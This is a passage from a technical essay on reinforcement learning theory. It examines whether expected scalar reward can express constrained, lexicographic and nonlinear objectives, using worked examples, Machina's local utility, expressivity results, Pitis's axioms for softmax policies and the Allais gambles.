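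The even mixture of Fast and Idle is also the best the robot can do. Without randomising, it can earn at most 2, from Careful. Randomising earns more because the limit applies to the average margin. On half its runs the robot goes Fast with a margin of −1, and the Idle runs bring the average up to 0. If Alice would object to any run with a negative margin, this objective does not express what she wants.

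She also cannot get the same behaviour by adding a reward for safety. If each unit of margin adds λ to the reward, Careful is worth 2, Fast 10 − λ and Idle λ. The even mixture of Fast and Idle is optimal only when the two tie, at λ = 5. Every other mixture of them is then worth 5 as well, so a maximiser may choose Fast every time. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one.

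Constrained objectives can violate continuity too. If the robot also has an option Slow, with a reward of 1 and a margin of 0, it prefers Careful to Slow and Slow to Fast. Continuity then requires some mixture of Careful and Fast to be exactly as good as Slow. But any chance of Fast makes the expected margin negative, so the mixture is worse than Slow. With no chance of Fast, the mixture is just Careful, which is better than Slow.

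### The published counterexample

Bowling and colleagues use histories to make both points. Their agent chooses L or R twice, so there are four histories. The agent maximises the expected total of r₁ while keeping the expected total of r₂ at or above 0.

| History | Total r₁ | Total r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

Their example against independence is correct. It compares A = ½·RL + ½·RR with B = LL. A has an expected r₁ of 0.5 and an expected r₂ of 0, so it meets the limit, and B doesn't. Each is then mixed evenly with RR. The mixture with A has an r₁ of 0.25 and an r₂ of 0.5, and the mixture with B has an r₁ of 0.5 and an r₂ of 0. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the mixture with B is preferred because its r₁ is higher.

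Their continuity example contains a mistake. They keep A, change B to ½·LR + ½·RR, and treat C = RR as a history that breaks the limit. But RR has an r₂ of 1, which meets the limit, and the independence example relies on this. B and RR both meet the limit with an r₁ of 0, so they are equally good and continuity holds for these three lotteries. They also look for a mixture of B and C that is as good as A, whereas the axiom requires a mixture of A and C that is as good as B.

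It is easy to repair by letting C be LR, which does break the limit (LL works equally well). Then A is better than B, and B is better than C. Any mixture of A and C with some chance of C has a negative r₂, so it is worse than B, while A on its own is better than B. The conclusion that constrained objectives can violate both axioms therefore stands.

### How the best policy depends on the start

In an ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal from every starting state. Szepesvári uses a two-state example to show that constrained problems lack this property. In the left state, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 of the main reward and −1 of the constrained reward. In the right state, it can only stay, which earns 1 of each. The expected total of the constrained reward must be at least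 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, only rewards from the first step count.

If 80 per cent of runs start on the left, the other 20 per cent add 0.2 to the expected constrained reward. The agent can therefore move right on 20 per cent of all runs, or a quarter of those that start on the left, and stay within the limit. Its expected main reward is then 0.4, while the best deterministic policy within the limit always stays and earns 0.2. If 60 per cent of runs start on the left, the agent should move right on two thirds of those. What the agent should do in the left state therefore depends on how often runs start elsewhere.

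The agent doesn't need much randomness, though. With a single discount factor and n limits, some optimal memoryless policy randomises in at most n states. Szepesvári notes that people may object even to this. If a company chooses at random what a customer sees on its website, it may find its decisions hard to explain or reproduce.

Ruling out randomness can make the problem much harder. With randomised policies and one discount factor, linear programming can find a policy that meets all the limits, if one exists. For deterministic policies, even deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. The proof that Szepesvári presents uses a network of towns joined by one-way roads, where a policy picks one road out of each town. The agent earns 1 each time it leaves home, and the discount factor is ½. If it gets back home every m steps, its return is 1/(1 − ½ᵐ). A lower and an upper limit can force this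 return to equal its value for m = N, where N is the number of towns. A deterministic policy can't visit another town twice before getting home, because it would then loop forever. It therefore meets both limits only if it visits every town exactly once and returns, and deciding whether such a tour exists is a well-known NP-hard problem.

Skalse and Abate study a constrained objective that ranks policies that miss the limit by how close they come to it, and policies that meet it by the main reward. They show that no Markov reward gives the same ranking except in special cases, such as when every policy meets the limit or when the main reward and the constrained reward already rank all policies alike. *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* places constrained problems in a wider family, whose goals are convex functions of the state-action frequencies, and shows that stationary Markov rewards cannot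 express these goals in general.

Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis looks limiting for anyone whose problem includes such constraints. Bowling and colleagues accept his mathematics but say that constrained objectives do not always fit their notion of "goals and purposes", because that notion includes the independence and continuity axioms. They disagree about whether a reasonable goal has to satisfy those axioms.

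### Strict priorities

A designer can also put safety strictly first, so that reward only breaks ties. Such a ranking is called lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary. Shakerinava and colleagues study Markov decision processes in which the agent maximises a list of rewards in this way. They point out that these objectives violate only continuity, whereas constrained objectives also violate independence.

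If the robot's options are ranked by safety margin first, Careful ranks above Fast, as before. An even mixture of Careful and Idle has a margin of 0.5, while an even mixture of Fast and Idle has a margin of 0, so the mixture with Careful still ranks higher. Independence holds in general because expected margin and expected reward are both linear in the mixture. Continuity fails just as it did under the constraint, because any chance of Fast makes a mixture of Careful and Fast worse than Slow.

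Because independence holds, the robot never needs to randomise. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that if every reward in the list is discounted, some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal from every starting state, just as with a single reward. In each state, the agent keeps the actions that are best for the first reward, then chooses among those using the second, and so on. They conclude that the basic properties of optimal policies don't depend on continuity.

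However, a strict priority on the safety margin makes the robot choose Idle, since no amount of reward makes up for even a slightly smaller margin. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that their approach suits only objectives that nobody should trade off, and that these may be uncommon in practice. A strict priority works better when several policies tie for the safest. In one of their examples, an agent has to reach a target, and the shortest path crosses an unsafe region. With a penalty, or a constraint that allows some risk, the agent may cut through part of the region. With a strict priority, or a constraint that allows no risk, it takes the shortest safe path.

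In a fixed, finite environment, a large enough penalty leads to the same optimal policy as a strict priority. For the robot, any penalty above 5 per unit of margin makes Idle the best policy. But the two objectives rank other policies differently. At a penalty of 100 per unit, a mixture of Careful with a 1 per cent chance of Fast is worth 1.08, so it beats Slow, which is worth 1, whereas a strict priority ranks the mixture below Slow. This difference matters if training stops before the agent finds the optimum.

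Strict priorities can also express some acceptable sets that a single reward cannot. Suppose Alice accepts exactly the policies that never crash and make a delivery on at least half of their trips. Mixing acceptable policies gives an acceptable policy, and mixing unacceptable ones gives an unacceptable policy, so this set passes both tests for range realisation, but it may still have no range realisation. If some policy always delivers without crashing and another sometimes crashes, Alice can mix them into one that almost always delivers and has as small a chance of crashing as she likes. Any single reward that favours deliveries will rank some of these mixtures above a policy that never crashes but delivers only half the time. A strict priority that puts avoiding crashes first and deliveries second ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one.

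### Limits on averages and limits on single runs

Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that many biological drives work like constraints. An animal has to keep its temperature, water and acidity within lethal limits, so each drive is more a minimum to satisfy than a quantity to maximise. They describe gathering food "while keeping risk within a survival budget" as a constrained objective. Its only optimal policy may be random, such as foraging with probability one half. They conclude that no scalar reward maximised in expectation can represent such a goal.

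They concede that having several drives is not enough for this conclusion. A fixed function can combine the drives into a single number, and if their relative importance changes with the situation, the state can record the situation. Some of their evidence supports only the existence of several drives. For example, they cite findings that individual dopamine neurons encode different prediction errors, but several signals are compatible with a single overall objective. Their case depends on the claim that the limits apply to expected values.

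A lethal limit, by contrast, applies to each history separately. An animal dies if its temperature goes too high, even if it would have stayed cool in other possible histories. A reward can express this kind of limit. The designer gives a low utility to every history in which the animal crosses the limit, and a history-based reward can add up to that utility. If the state records the temperature, a Markov reward is enough. When the animal can avoid crossing the limit altogether, the policies that never cross it form a face, so even equal realisation is possible.

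Often the animal can't avoid all risk, because it will starve if it never forages. It still doesn't need a fixed limit on risk, because it can maximize ordinary expected utility. Suppose it can expect five more offspring if it survives, and a foraging trip carries a 1 per cent chance of death. The risk lowers its expected offspring by 0.05, so the trip is worthwhile if the food raises them by more than that. Hamidi and Deacon's conclusion would hold for an animal that kept its average risk below a fixed level however much food it could gain, but lethal limits alone do not show that any animal behaves this way.

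Alice can sometimes turn a limit on an average into a limit on single runs by making the runs longer. For example, she can make each run 100 insurance claims long and give a reward of 1 at the end if the agent has escalated between 10 and 20 of them. This reward depends on the history, but it becomes Markov if the state includes the number of claims so far and the number escalated. An agent that keeps count can meet the requirement on every run.

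However, this requirement differs from the original one. An agent that escalates each claim independently with probability 15 per cent meets the original requirement, but it escalates between 10 and 20 claims on only about 88 per cent of runs. An agent that escalates all 100 claims on 15 per cent of runs and none on the rest also meets the original requirement, but it never meets the new one.

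## Objectives that are not linear in the mixture, and how to optimise them

A limit on an average makes an objective depend on the whole lottery over histories. Many training methods create the same dependence more smoothly, for example by adding a bonus for unpredictable behaviour to the expected reward. To model an agent with such an objective, we can replace expected utility with a function F that scores each lottery, or each set of state-action frequencies. Expected utility is the special case in which F is linear in the mixture.

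### Favouring and penalising mixtures

F is concave if a mixture always scores at least the weighted average of its parts, and convex if it always scores at most that average. Concave objectives tend to favour mixing and convex ones tend to penalise it. Three departures from expected reward are common:

- An entropy bonus rewards unpredictability. The entropy of a distribution is −Σ p·log p, which is 0 if one outcome is certain and log 2, or about 0.69, for a fair coin toss. Entropy is concave.
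- A divergence penalty keeps the agent close to a reference policy. It subtracts Σ p(a)·log(p(a)/p₀(a)), where p is the agent's probability for an action and p₀ the reference policy's. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the two policies agree. Subtracting it from a linear objective makes the objective concave.
- A variance penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance of the return. The variance of a mixture is the average variance of its parts plus the variance of their means, so mixing tends to add variance. The objective is therefore convex.

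The table shows scores for an agent that chooses once between two actions, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0. The reference policy chooses the action with reward 1 with probability 0.2.

| Objective | Sure 1 | Sure 0 | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Expected reward plus entropy | 1 | 0 | 1.19 |
| Expected reward minus divergence | −0.61 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
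| Mean minus 3 times variance | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |

Different functions can produce the same ranking, so the shape of F can mislead. For example, if rewards are never negative, the cube of expected reward is convex but ranks lotteries exactly as expected reward does. What matters for behaviour is whether some mixture is better than all its parts or worse than all of them. In the table, the even mixture is better than both parts under the entropy and divergence objectives and worse than both under the variance objective, so all three violate betweenness as well as independence.

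An entropy bonus also depends on which distribution's entropy it rewards. In the two-step environment, the even mixture of 12 and 21 has the same state-action frequencies as the policy that tosses a fair coin in each state, so a bonus for the entropy of those frequencies is the same for both. But the entropy of the histories is log 2 for the mixture, which produces two histories, and log 4 for the coin-tossing policy, which produces four.

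### A penalty on variance

Suppose the objective is the mean minus 3 times the variance. A gamble that pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p), so it scores p − 3p(1 − p). A sure 1 scores 1 and a sure 0 scores 0, so the agent prefers the sure 1. If we mix each of them evenly with a sure 0, the sure 1 becomes a 50 per cent chance of 1, which scores −0.25, and the sure 0 is unchanged. The agent now prefers the sure 0, and this reversal violates even the weakest version of independence. The agent would also choose a sure 0 over a 60 per cent chance of 1, which scores −0.12, even though the gamble never pays less than 0.

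Bowling and colleagues discuss a variance penalty in a task with two rewards. The first is 0 or 1 at random, and the agent then chooses whether the second is 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so the total is always 1. A memoryless agent can't do this if the state does not record the first reward. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their timing axiom, temporal γ-indifference, and say that adding information to the state fixes it.

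This is right about the best policy, but the ranking of the other policies also violates independence. With even odds for the first reward and a multiplier of 3, the scores are:

| Policy for the second reward | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite of the first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
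| Even mixture of "always 1" and "always 0" | 0, 1 or 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The mixture scores less than either of its parts, which could not happen if the score were an expected value. If the state includes the first reward, the designer can write a Markov reward that makes the opposite policy optimal, but no reward, even one that depends on the whole history, reproduces the full ranking.

### Local utility

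Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, starts from experiments in which people systematically violate independence. He shows that much of expected-utility analysis survives if preferences are smooth, meaning that F has a derivative. Near a lottery A, any smooth function is almost linear:

F(B) − F(A) ≈ Σ [B(x) − A(x)] · u(x; A).

Here u(x; A) is the rate at which F rises as outcome x becomes more likely, starting from A. Machina calls it the local utility function. For small changes to A, the agent behaves as if it maximised the expectation of u(x; A), but a different starting lottery generally has a different local utility function.

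For the mean minus 3 times the variance, the local utility of a return x is x − 3(x − m)², apart from a constant, where m is the mean of the starting lottery. Suppose the only returns are 0 and 1. If the agent starts with a 50 per cent chance of 1, the local utility of 1 is higher than that of 0 by 1, so a small increase in that chance raises the score. If it starts with a 20 per cent chance, the local utility of 1 is lower by 0.8, so a small decrease raises the score. An agent that improves its score in small steps would therefore end up certain to get 1 in the first case and certain to get 0 in the second.

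The second case shows why Bardsley (1993) warns in *Local utility functions* that a local utility function does not stay the same under large changes in risk. The local utility function at a 20 per cent chance ranks a sure 0 above a sure 1, but the agent prefers the sure 1.

Machina showed that an agent dislikes every increase in risk that leaves the mean unchanged exactly when all its local utility functions are concave. *Local Utility and Multivariate Risk Aversion* extends this result to outcomes with several dimensions. The variance penalty's local utilities are all concave, but each starts to fall once x is more than 1/6 above the mean, so the agent can turn down a chance of a higher return even when it carries no added risk of a lower one.

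If every local utility ranks A at least as high as B, then A stays at least as good when we mix both with any third lottery in the same proportion, because we can turn the mixture with B into the mixture with A through many small changes, none of which lowers F. The converse also holds, as *Affine Gateaux Differentials and the von Mises Statistical Calculus* (2024) explains, so independence holds for exactly those comparisons on which the local utilities agree.

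### Recomputing the reward during training

The same idea gives a training method. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines "general utility" as any function of the policy's state-action frequencies. If the function is smooth, its derivative with respect to the frequency of a state-action pair can serve as the reward for that pair. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its frequencies.
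2. Compute the derivative of F at those frequencies and use it as the reward.
3. Change the policy slightly to increase its expected return under this reward.
4. Go back to the first step, because the frequencies have changed and the reward with them.

*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) calls the recomputed reward a pseudo-reward and uses a formula that closely resembles the one for ordinary rewards. Increasing the probability of action a in state s changes F at a rate equal to the frequency of s times the expected pseudo-reward from taking a there and then following the current policy.

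Near the current policy, the task is almost an ordinary Markov decision process. But *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* points out that dynamic programming does not apply to the task as a whole. Planning backwards requires knowing the later rewards, and here those depend on the policy in every state.

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions and maximises entropy. Apart from a constant, the pseudo-reward for an action with probability p is −log p, so rarer actions have higher pseudo-rewards. If the agent takes action 1 with probability 0.8, the pseudo-reward is 0.22 for action 1 and 1.61 for action 2. The agent should therefore take action 2 more often, but not always, because action 1 would then have the higher pseudo-reward and the agent would switch back and forth forever. If it instead follows "always action 2" with probability ¼ and its old policy otherwise,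 its probability of action 1 drops to 0.6. A second such step, with probability 1/6, brings it to 0.5, which is optimal.

Using the final reward from the start next time would not be reliable. At even odds, both actions earn 0.69, so every policy has the same expected return under this frozen reward. An agent trained on it might always take action 1, a policy with the lowest possible entropy.

A tie of this kind occurs whenever the best policy is a mixture. At the optimum, no small change can improve F, so every part of the mixture earns the same under the local reward. If F is concave, the optimal mixture and each of its parts are all optimal under the frozen reward.

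### Multipliers that never settle

The robot that must keep its average safety margin at 0 or above faces the same problem. Its best policy is an even mixture of Fast and Idle. Adding 5 times the margin to the reward makes Fast, Idle and all their mixtures tie.

A standard method for constrained problems adjusts this multiplier during training, raising it when the margin is too low and lowering it when the margin is higher than necessary. While the multiplier is below 5, the robot's best option is Fast, which has a margin of −1, so the multiplier rises. Above 5, the best option is Idle, which has a margin of +1, so the multiplier falls. The multiplier hovers around 5 while the robot alternates between the two options, spending about half of its training on each. The average over training approaches the right mixture, although the robot never follows that mixture at any one moment. To use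 the mixture, the designer has to save the policies from training and draw one at random before each run.

Elad Hazan and colleagues used a similar method in 2019 to train agents that spread their visits evenly over the states of an environment. In each round, they trained a new policy on the current pseudo-reward and added it to a growing mixture. In *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* (2021), Tom Zahavy and colleagues described such methods as a game between one player who chooses the policy and another who chooses the reward. (The name "convex MDP" comes from minimising a convex function, which is the same as maximising a concave one.)

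The game comes from a property of concave functions. At each point on its graph, a concave function has a tangent, a linear function that touches the graph there and lies on or above it everywhere else. The function's value at a point is therefore the lowest value that any tangent has there. Each tangent is an ordinary expected reward plus a constant. So the agent chooses a policy to maximise its lowest score over all the tangents, while its opponent keeps switching to the tangent that gives the current policy the lowest score.

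*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) notes that researchers have analysed such algorithms extensively in theory but have rarely tested them on large problems. Most of these algorithms also optimise only one objective at a time.

### Many runs or one

Frequencies describe the average over infinitely many runs, while a designer may care about a single run. This difference doesn't matter for expected reward, but Mirco Mutti and colleagues showed in 2022 that it can matter a great deal for nonlinear objectives.

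Suppose a designer wants the agent to use both actions equally in the two-step environment, and measures this by the entropy of the action frequencies across all runs. An even mixture of 11 and 22 gets the highest possible score because each action makes up half of all choices, even though each run uses only one of the actions. If the designer instead computes the entropy of each run and then averages, that mixture scores 0, and 12 and 21 get the highest score.

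Computing the objective on each run and then averaging also makes it linear in the mixture again. The entropy of the actions in one run is a function of the history, so it can serve as a utility, and a history-based reward can express it. The same holds for batches of ten runs if each batch counts as one long run.

### When a search over fixed rewards is enough

For convex objectives, the tangents lie below the graph, so the function's value is the highest of its tangents. The agent then wants the highest score over all policies and all these rewards, which no longer involves an opponent. The designer can try one reward at a time, find the best policy for each and keep the best result. The mean minus 3 times the variance, for example, is the highest value of

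E[G − 3(G − t)²]

over all targets t, where G is the return, because the average squared distance from t is smallest when t is the mean. For any fixed t, the expression in brackets is an ordinary utility. In the task with two rewards, a target of 1 gives totals of 0, 1 and 2 utilities of −3, 1 and −1. The best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, as before.

A convex function on a polytope reaches its highest value at a corner, so when the objective is convex and the task has a fixed length, some deterministic policy is optimal, though it may need memory. A history-based reward can make that policy the only optimal one, apart from its behaviour in situations it never reaches. No such reward can do this when the best policy is a mixture.

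Conditional value-at-risk, a common measure in finance, works the same way. It is the average return in the worst cases, such as the worst half. By this measure, a sure 0 scores 0 and a fair gamble between −1 and 2 scores −1, so the sure 0 is better. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* mixes each evenly with a sure 2. The worst half of the first mixture is all zeros, so it scores 0. The second mixture gives −1 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, so its worst half averages 0.5 and it is now better. This reversal violates independence, but the designer can still find the best policy by trying different thresholds and, for each one, penalising returns by how far they fall below it.

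These utilities depend on the total return, so the agent has to know how much reward it has already received. The paper adds this running total, called the stock, to the state and rescales it at each step if rewards are discounted. The paper's planning method, distributional dynamic programming, stores the whole distribution of future returns for each state and stock, whereas ordinary dynamic programming stores only an average. Such methods can maximise only linear or exponential utilities of the return if the state doesn't include the stock. Adding it lets them maximise any expected utility of the return in undiscounted tasks of fixed length.

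For most of these utilities, ordinary reinforcement learning would also work once the state includes the stock. The designer can define each step's reward as the change in utility when the stock changes. Bowling and colleagues turn a utility over histories into a reward in the same way.

The stock also lets researchers train one agent for many targets. In an example from the paper, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects and tries to bring its stock as close to zero as possible. It collects three apples if its stock starts at −3 and two if it starts at −2. In the video game Pong, a single trained agent could reach various scores that the researchers chose in advance.

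### Optimal policies without expected reward

Planning backwards requires only part of independence. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) uses a one-way version called consistency. If A is at least as good as B, then A mixed with C must be at least as good as B mixed with C at the same probability, but the converse need not hold. Mixing can therefore turn a strict preference into indifference, but it can't reverse a strict preference or break a tie.

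For tasks of fixed length, if the ranking of lotteries is complete, transitive and consistent, then some deterministic policy is optimal from every history that the agent can reach. The proof works backwards from the last decision, where the agent picks the action that leads to the best lottery. At each earlier decision, consistency guarantees that improving what happens after each possible observation can't make the whole plan worse.

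Some rankings meet these conditions although no expected reward represents them. In an example from Colaço Carr and colleagues, an agent treats one event as unacceptable. It ranks lotteries with no chance of the event by expected utility, and ranks all others below these, ordered only by how likely the event is. If one safe lottery is better than another, mixing each with the same chance of the event makes them equally good, so full independence fails but consistency holds. (The published formula allows a positive constant, which would give lotteries a higher score when the event is more likely, so the constant has to be zero or negative.) A strict priority is another example.

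Neither ranking is continuous, which is why they can be consistent without being expected utilities. Consistency includes the equal-preference version of independence, so a complete, transitive and consistent ranking that also satisfies the stronger form of continuity must be an expected utility. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* similarly shows that any objective that meets its condition "indifference to mixtures", which amounts to consistency, and doesn't change too abruptly is an expected utility. An objective that gives 1 to lotteries that never produce a negative return and 0 to all others meets the condition but jumps as soon as a loss becomes possible, so it isn't an expected utility. Distributional dynamic programming can still optimise it in tasks of fixed length without discounting.

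The smooth objectives in this section therefore violate consistency unless they are equivalent to an expected utility, and when they violate it, an optimal policy in this strict sense may not exist. In the task with two rewards, the variance-penalised agent plans to take the opposite of the first reward. But once it has received a 1, it can guarantee a total of either 1 or 2, and it prefers 2. So no policy is best both from the start and from that later point. Colaço Carr and colleagues construct a similar example to show that completeness and transitivity alone do not guarantee an optimal policy.

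They also consider agents with limited memory, which see only some feature of the history. Such an agent can behave optimally if and only if, whenever histories of the same length look the same to it, at least one action is optimal after all of them. The opposite-actions task does not meet this condition if the agent has forgotten its first action.

### Which ways of stating an objective express more

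The designer also has to decide whether to apply a non-linear function before or after averaging. Suppose she wants the agent to take action 2 exactly once in the two-step environment and uses f(n) = 1 − |n − 1|, where n is the number of times it takes action 2.

| Behaviour | Average of f over runs | f of the average count |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin in each state | ½ | 1 |
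| ½·11 + ½·22 | 0 | 1 |

Subramani and colleagues compare both options with 15 other formalisms for stating an objective. They count one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They consider only memoryless policies, which may randomise, and determine whether this relation holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs of formalisms.

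Averaging an arbitrary function of the return is as expressive as averaging an arbitrary function of the history. The proof chooses rewards that give every history a different return, so the function can recover the history from the return alone. The function may therefore have to be extremely irregular, and Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the result's practical importance.

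Applying a function after averaging can express tasks that no function of the history can. For example, a designer may want some history to occur with probability at least one half and not care whether it is higher. The 1 per cent crash limit has the same structure if all policies within the limit are equally good.

Subramani and colleagues also find that, for memoryless policies, functions of the frequencies are exactly as expressive as functions of the lottery over histories. Two memoryless policies with the same frequencies choose alike in every state they reach, so they also produce the same lottery over histories. The mixtures ½·12 + ½·21 and ½·11 + ½·22 have the same frequencies but no history in common, which is consistent with the result because neither mixture is a memoryless policy.

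Temporal logic, reward machines with discounting, long-run average reward, objectives that add an entropy bonus or a similar term, and functions of a single average return can each express something that the other four can't. For example, temporal logic can distinguish an agent that leaves a room with probability 0.001 at each step, and so is certain to leave eventually, from one that never leaves. A reward machine with discounting can't treat these two policies as completely different, because its scores change only slightly when the policy changes slightly. But a temporal-logic formula is either true or false of a history, so it can't strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment, whereas Markov rewards can. Long-run average reward ignores anything that happens only at the beginning.

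Even a numerical score for every policy can't express some rankings with strict priorities, because they need more distinctions than the real numbers provide. Subramani and colleagues conclude that none of the 17 formalisms is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current methods.

### Chance and choice

Many agents are trained with an entropy bonus, and their objective violates independence wherever they have a choice. Pitis (2026) argues in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that the independence axiom should apply only to chance in the environment, and that the agent's own choices need separate axioms.

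He wants to justify the softmax policy, also called the Boltzmann policy, which takes an action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ). Here Q is the value of taking the action and then continuing, and β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. This policy maximises the average of Q plus 1/β times the entropy of the action probabilities. The resulting value of a state is

V = Σ π(a)·Q(a) + H(π)/β = (1/β)·log Σ exp(β·Q(a)),

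where π(a) is the probability of action a and H is entropy. Independence would require V to be the first sum alone. For a softmax agent, that would mean that an extra option can lower the value of a state. With β = 1 and a single action worth 1, the state is worth 1. If the agent gains a second action worth 0, it takes this worse action 27 per cent of the time, so the average drops to 0.73. With the entropy bonus, the value rises to 1.31.

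Unlike in his 2019 paper, Pitis applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms only to lotteries over deterministic plans, where all randomness comes from the environment. Dynamic consistency, one of his earlier axioms, then gives a reward and a discount for each state and action. Pitis also assumes that the agent averages over the environment's randomness in the usual way even when its later choices will be random.

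Two further axioms cover the agent's choices. Both have a part about the policy and a part about value:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, is separate from the independence axiom. Policy IIA says that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their Q values, so adding a third action doesn't change it. Value IIA says that the probability of an action depends only on how much value the state would lose without it.
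- Monotonicity says that a better action has a higher probability, and that improving an action never lowers the value of the state.

With at least three actions and discounts below 1, these axioms hold exactly when the agent follows a softmax policy for some positive β and values states by the formula above.

The first half of the proof derives the policy. Let ψ(d) be the ratio between the probabilities of two actions whose Q values differ by d. With three actions, multiplying the first-to-second ratio by the second-to-third ratio gives the first-to-third ratio, so ψ(d₁)·ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the corresponding differences in Q value. The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd).

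The second half derives the entropy bonus. Value IIA implies that removing an action with probability p lowers the value by an amount f(p) that depends only on p. If we build up a set of three actions one at a time, the total value must be the same whichever order we add them in. The only f consistent with this condition and the softmax policy is f(p) = −(1/β)·log(1 − p). Adding up these amounts gives the formula for V.

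For example, let β = 1 and let three actions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their Q values can then be log 6, log 3 and 0, or about 1.79, 1.10 and 0. The average Q value is 1.40 and the entropy is 0.90, so the state's value is their sum, 2.30. Removing the third action would lower the value to log 9, or about 2.20. The loss is 0.105, which equals −log 0.9, and by Value IIA it would be the same for removing any action with a 10 per cent probability in any state.

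Value IIA is new, and Pitis acknowledges that it is a strong assumption on which much of the result depends. Policy IIA and monotonicity already determine the softmax policy but say little about the value of a state. Value IIA constrains that value and rules out the ordinary average. If several actions are equally good, removing one leaves the average unchanged, so the loss is zero however many actions there are, but the probability of each action is ½ with two actions and ⅓ with three. Pitis shows that either of two other assumptions could replace Value IIA. The first is that if an action's Q value rises slightly, V rises by that amount times the action's probability. The second is that the value includes a bonus or penalty that is a sum over actions. Someone who doubts that an agent should value its own randomness has reason to doubt all three assumptions.

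The theorem also doesn't determine β. Doubling all rewards and halving β gives the same policy, so a value of β is meaningful only once the scale of the rewards is fixed. With only two actions, the axioms don't single out the softmax policy. Pitis warns against IIA when some actions are near-duplicates. If a language model chooses among ten paraphrases of one answer and one different answer, all equally good, a softmax policy gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91 per cent. One remedy is to group similar actions, choose a group and then choose within it.

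Training language models on human feedback usually involves a divergence penalty. The policy is then proportional to π₀(a)·exp(βQ), where π₀ is the reference policy. Pitis suggests that a generalised IIA that also takes the reference probabilities into account would cover this case.

Under his axioms, the value of a random choice depends on whether the agent or the environment makes it. Suppose two actions are each worth 1 and β is 1. If the environment picks one by a fair toss, the result is worth 1, but if the agent makes the same toss, the state is worth 1.69. The actions and their consequences have the same probabilities in both cases. Pitis explains the difference as the value of being able to choose, since an agent that makes its own choice could still change its mind. He takes this value as a premise and says the axioms do not explain it. An agent that completely knows a fixed environment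 can learn nothing that would give it a reason to change its mind. Pitis also proves that the agent's actual expected return never falls as β rises and the entropy bonus shrinks, so in such an environment the bonus can lower that return but never raise it.

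## Reasons people give for caring about the mixture: risk, fairness and variety

Pitis assumes that choosing at random has value, but people who violate independence usually have reasons for doing so. They may want to guard against the worst result, give everyone affected an equal chance, or avoid settling on one option. Caution can lead someone to prefer either option to a mixture of them, while concern for fairness can lead them to prefer the mixture.

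### The Allais gambles

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais presented a set of choices to economists at a conference in Paris, and their answers contradicted expected utility. In the best-known version, people choose between gambles 1A and 1B, and then separately between 2A and 2B. The table shows what each gamble pays, depending on which of 100 numbered tickets someone draws.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
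|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1B | 0 | 5 million | 1 million |
| 2A | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| 2B | 0 | 5 million | 0 |

Most people choose 1A and 2B. They don't want to give up a certain million for a gamble that might pay nothing. In the second pair they will probably win nothing with either option, so they accept a slightly smaller chance of winning for a much larger prize.

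Choosing both 1A and 2B violates independence. Tickets 12–100 pay the same under 1A and 1B, and the same under 2A and 2B, so they should not affect either choice. Without them, both pairs offer a choice between a sure million and a 10/11 chance of five million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, choosing 1A requires 0.11·u(1 million) > 0.10·u(5 million), and choosing 2B requires 0.11·u(1 million) < 0.10·u(5 million). No utility function meets both conditions, however averse to risk the person is.

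Savage made the Allais choices himself, then laid out the gambles by ticket number and reversed his preference in the second pair. He wrote that he had "corrected an error". Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people also see their own violations as errors.

*On The Independence Axiom* defends the original choices on the grounds that tickets 12–100 are part of a guarantee in the first pair, which anyone who chooses 1B gives up, while the second pair has no guarantee to lose. The essay also argues that a large safety net in the common part lets people take more risk with the rest. That argument predicts the opposite of the Allais pattern, in which people are cautious when the common tickets pay a million and take the risk when they pay nothing.

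In 2021 Elif Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues tested whether people want certainty itself or just want to avoid winning nothing. They added a third pair of gambles, in which neither pays a fixed amount but only one can pay nothing. The desire to avoid winning nothing had a statistically significant effect on choices, while the desire for certainty did not. This fits the idea that people care about the worst possible result.

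A defender of independence can reply, as Thornley does, that disappointment is part of the outcome. But someone may want a guarantee without expecting to feel disappointed, perhaps because she thinks the worst result deserves more weight than its probability when judging a gamble.

### Giving the worst result more weight

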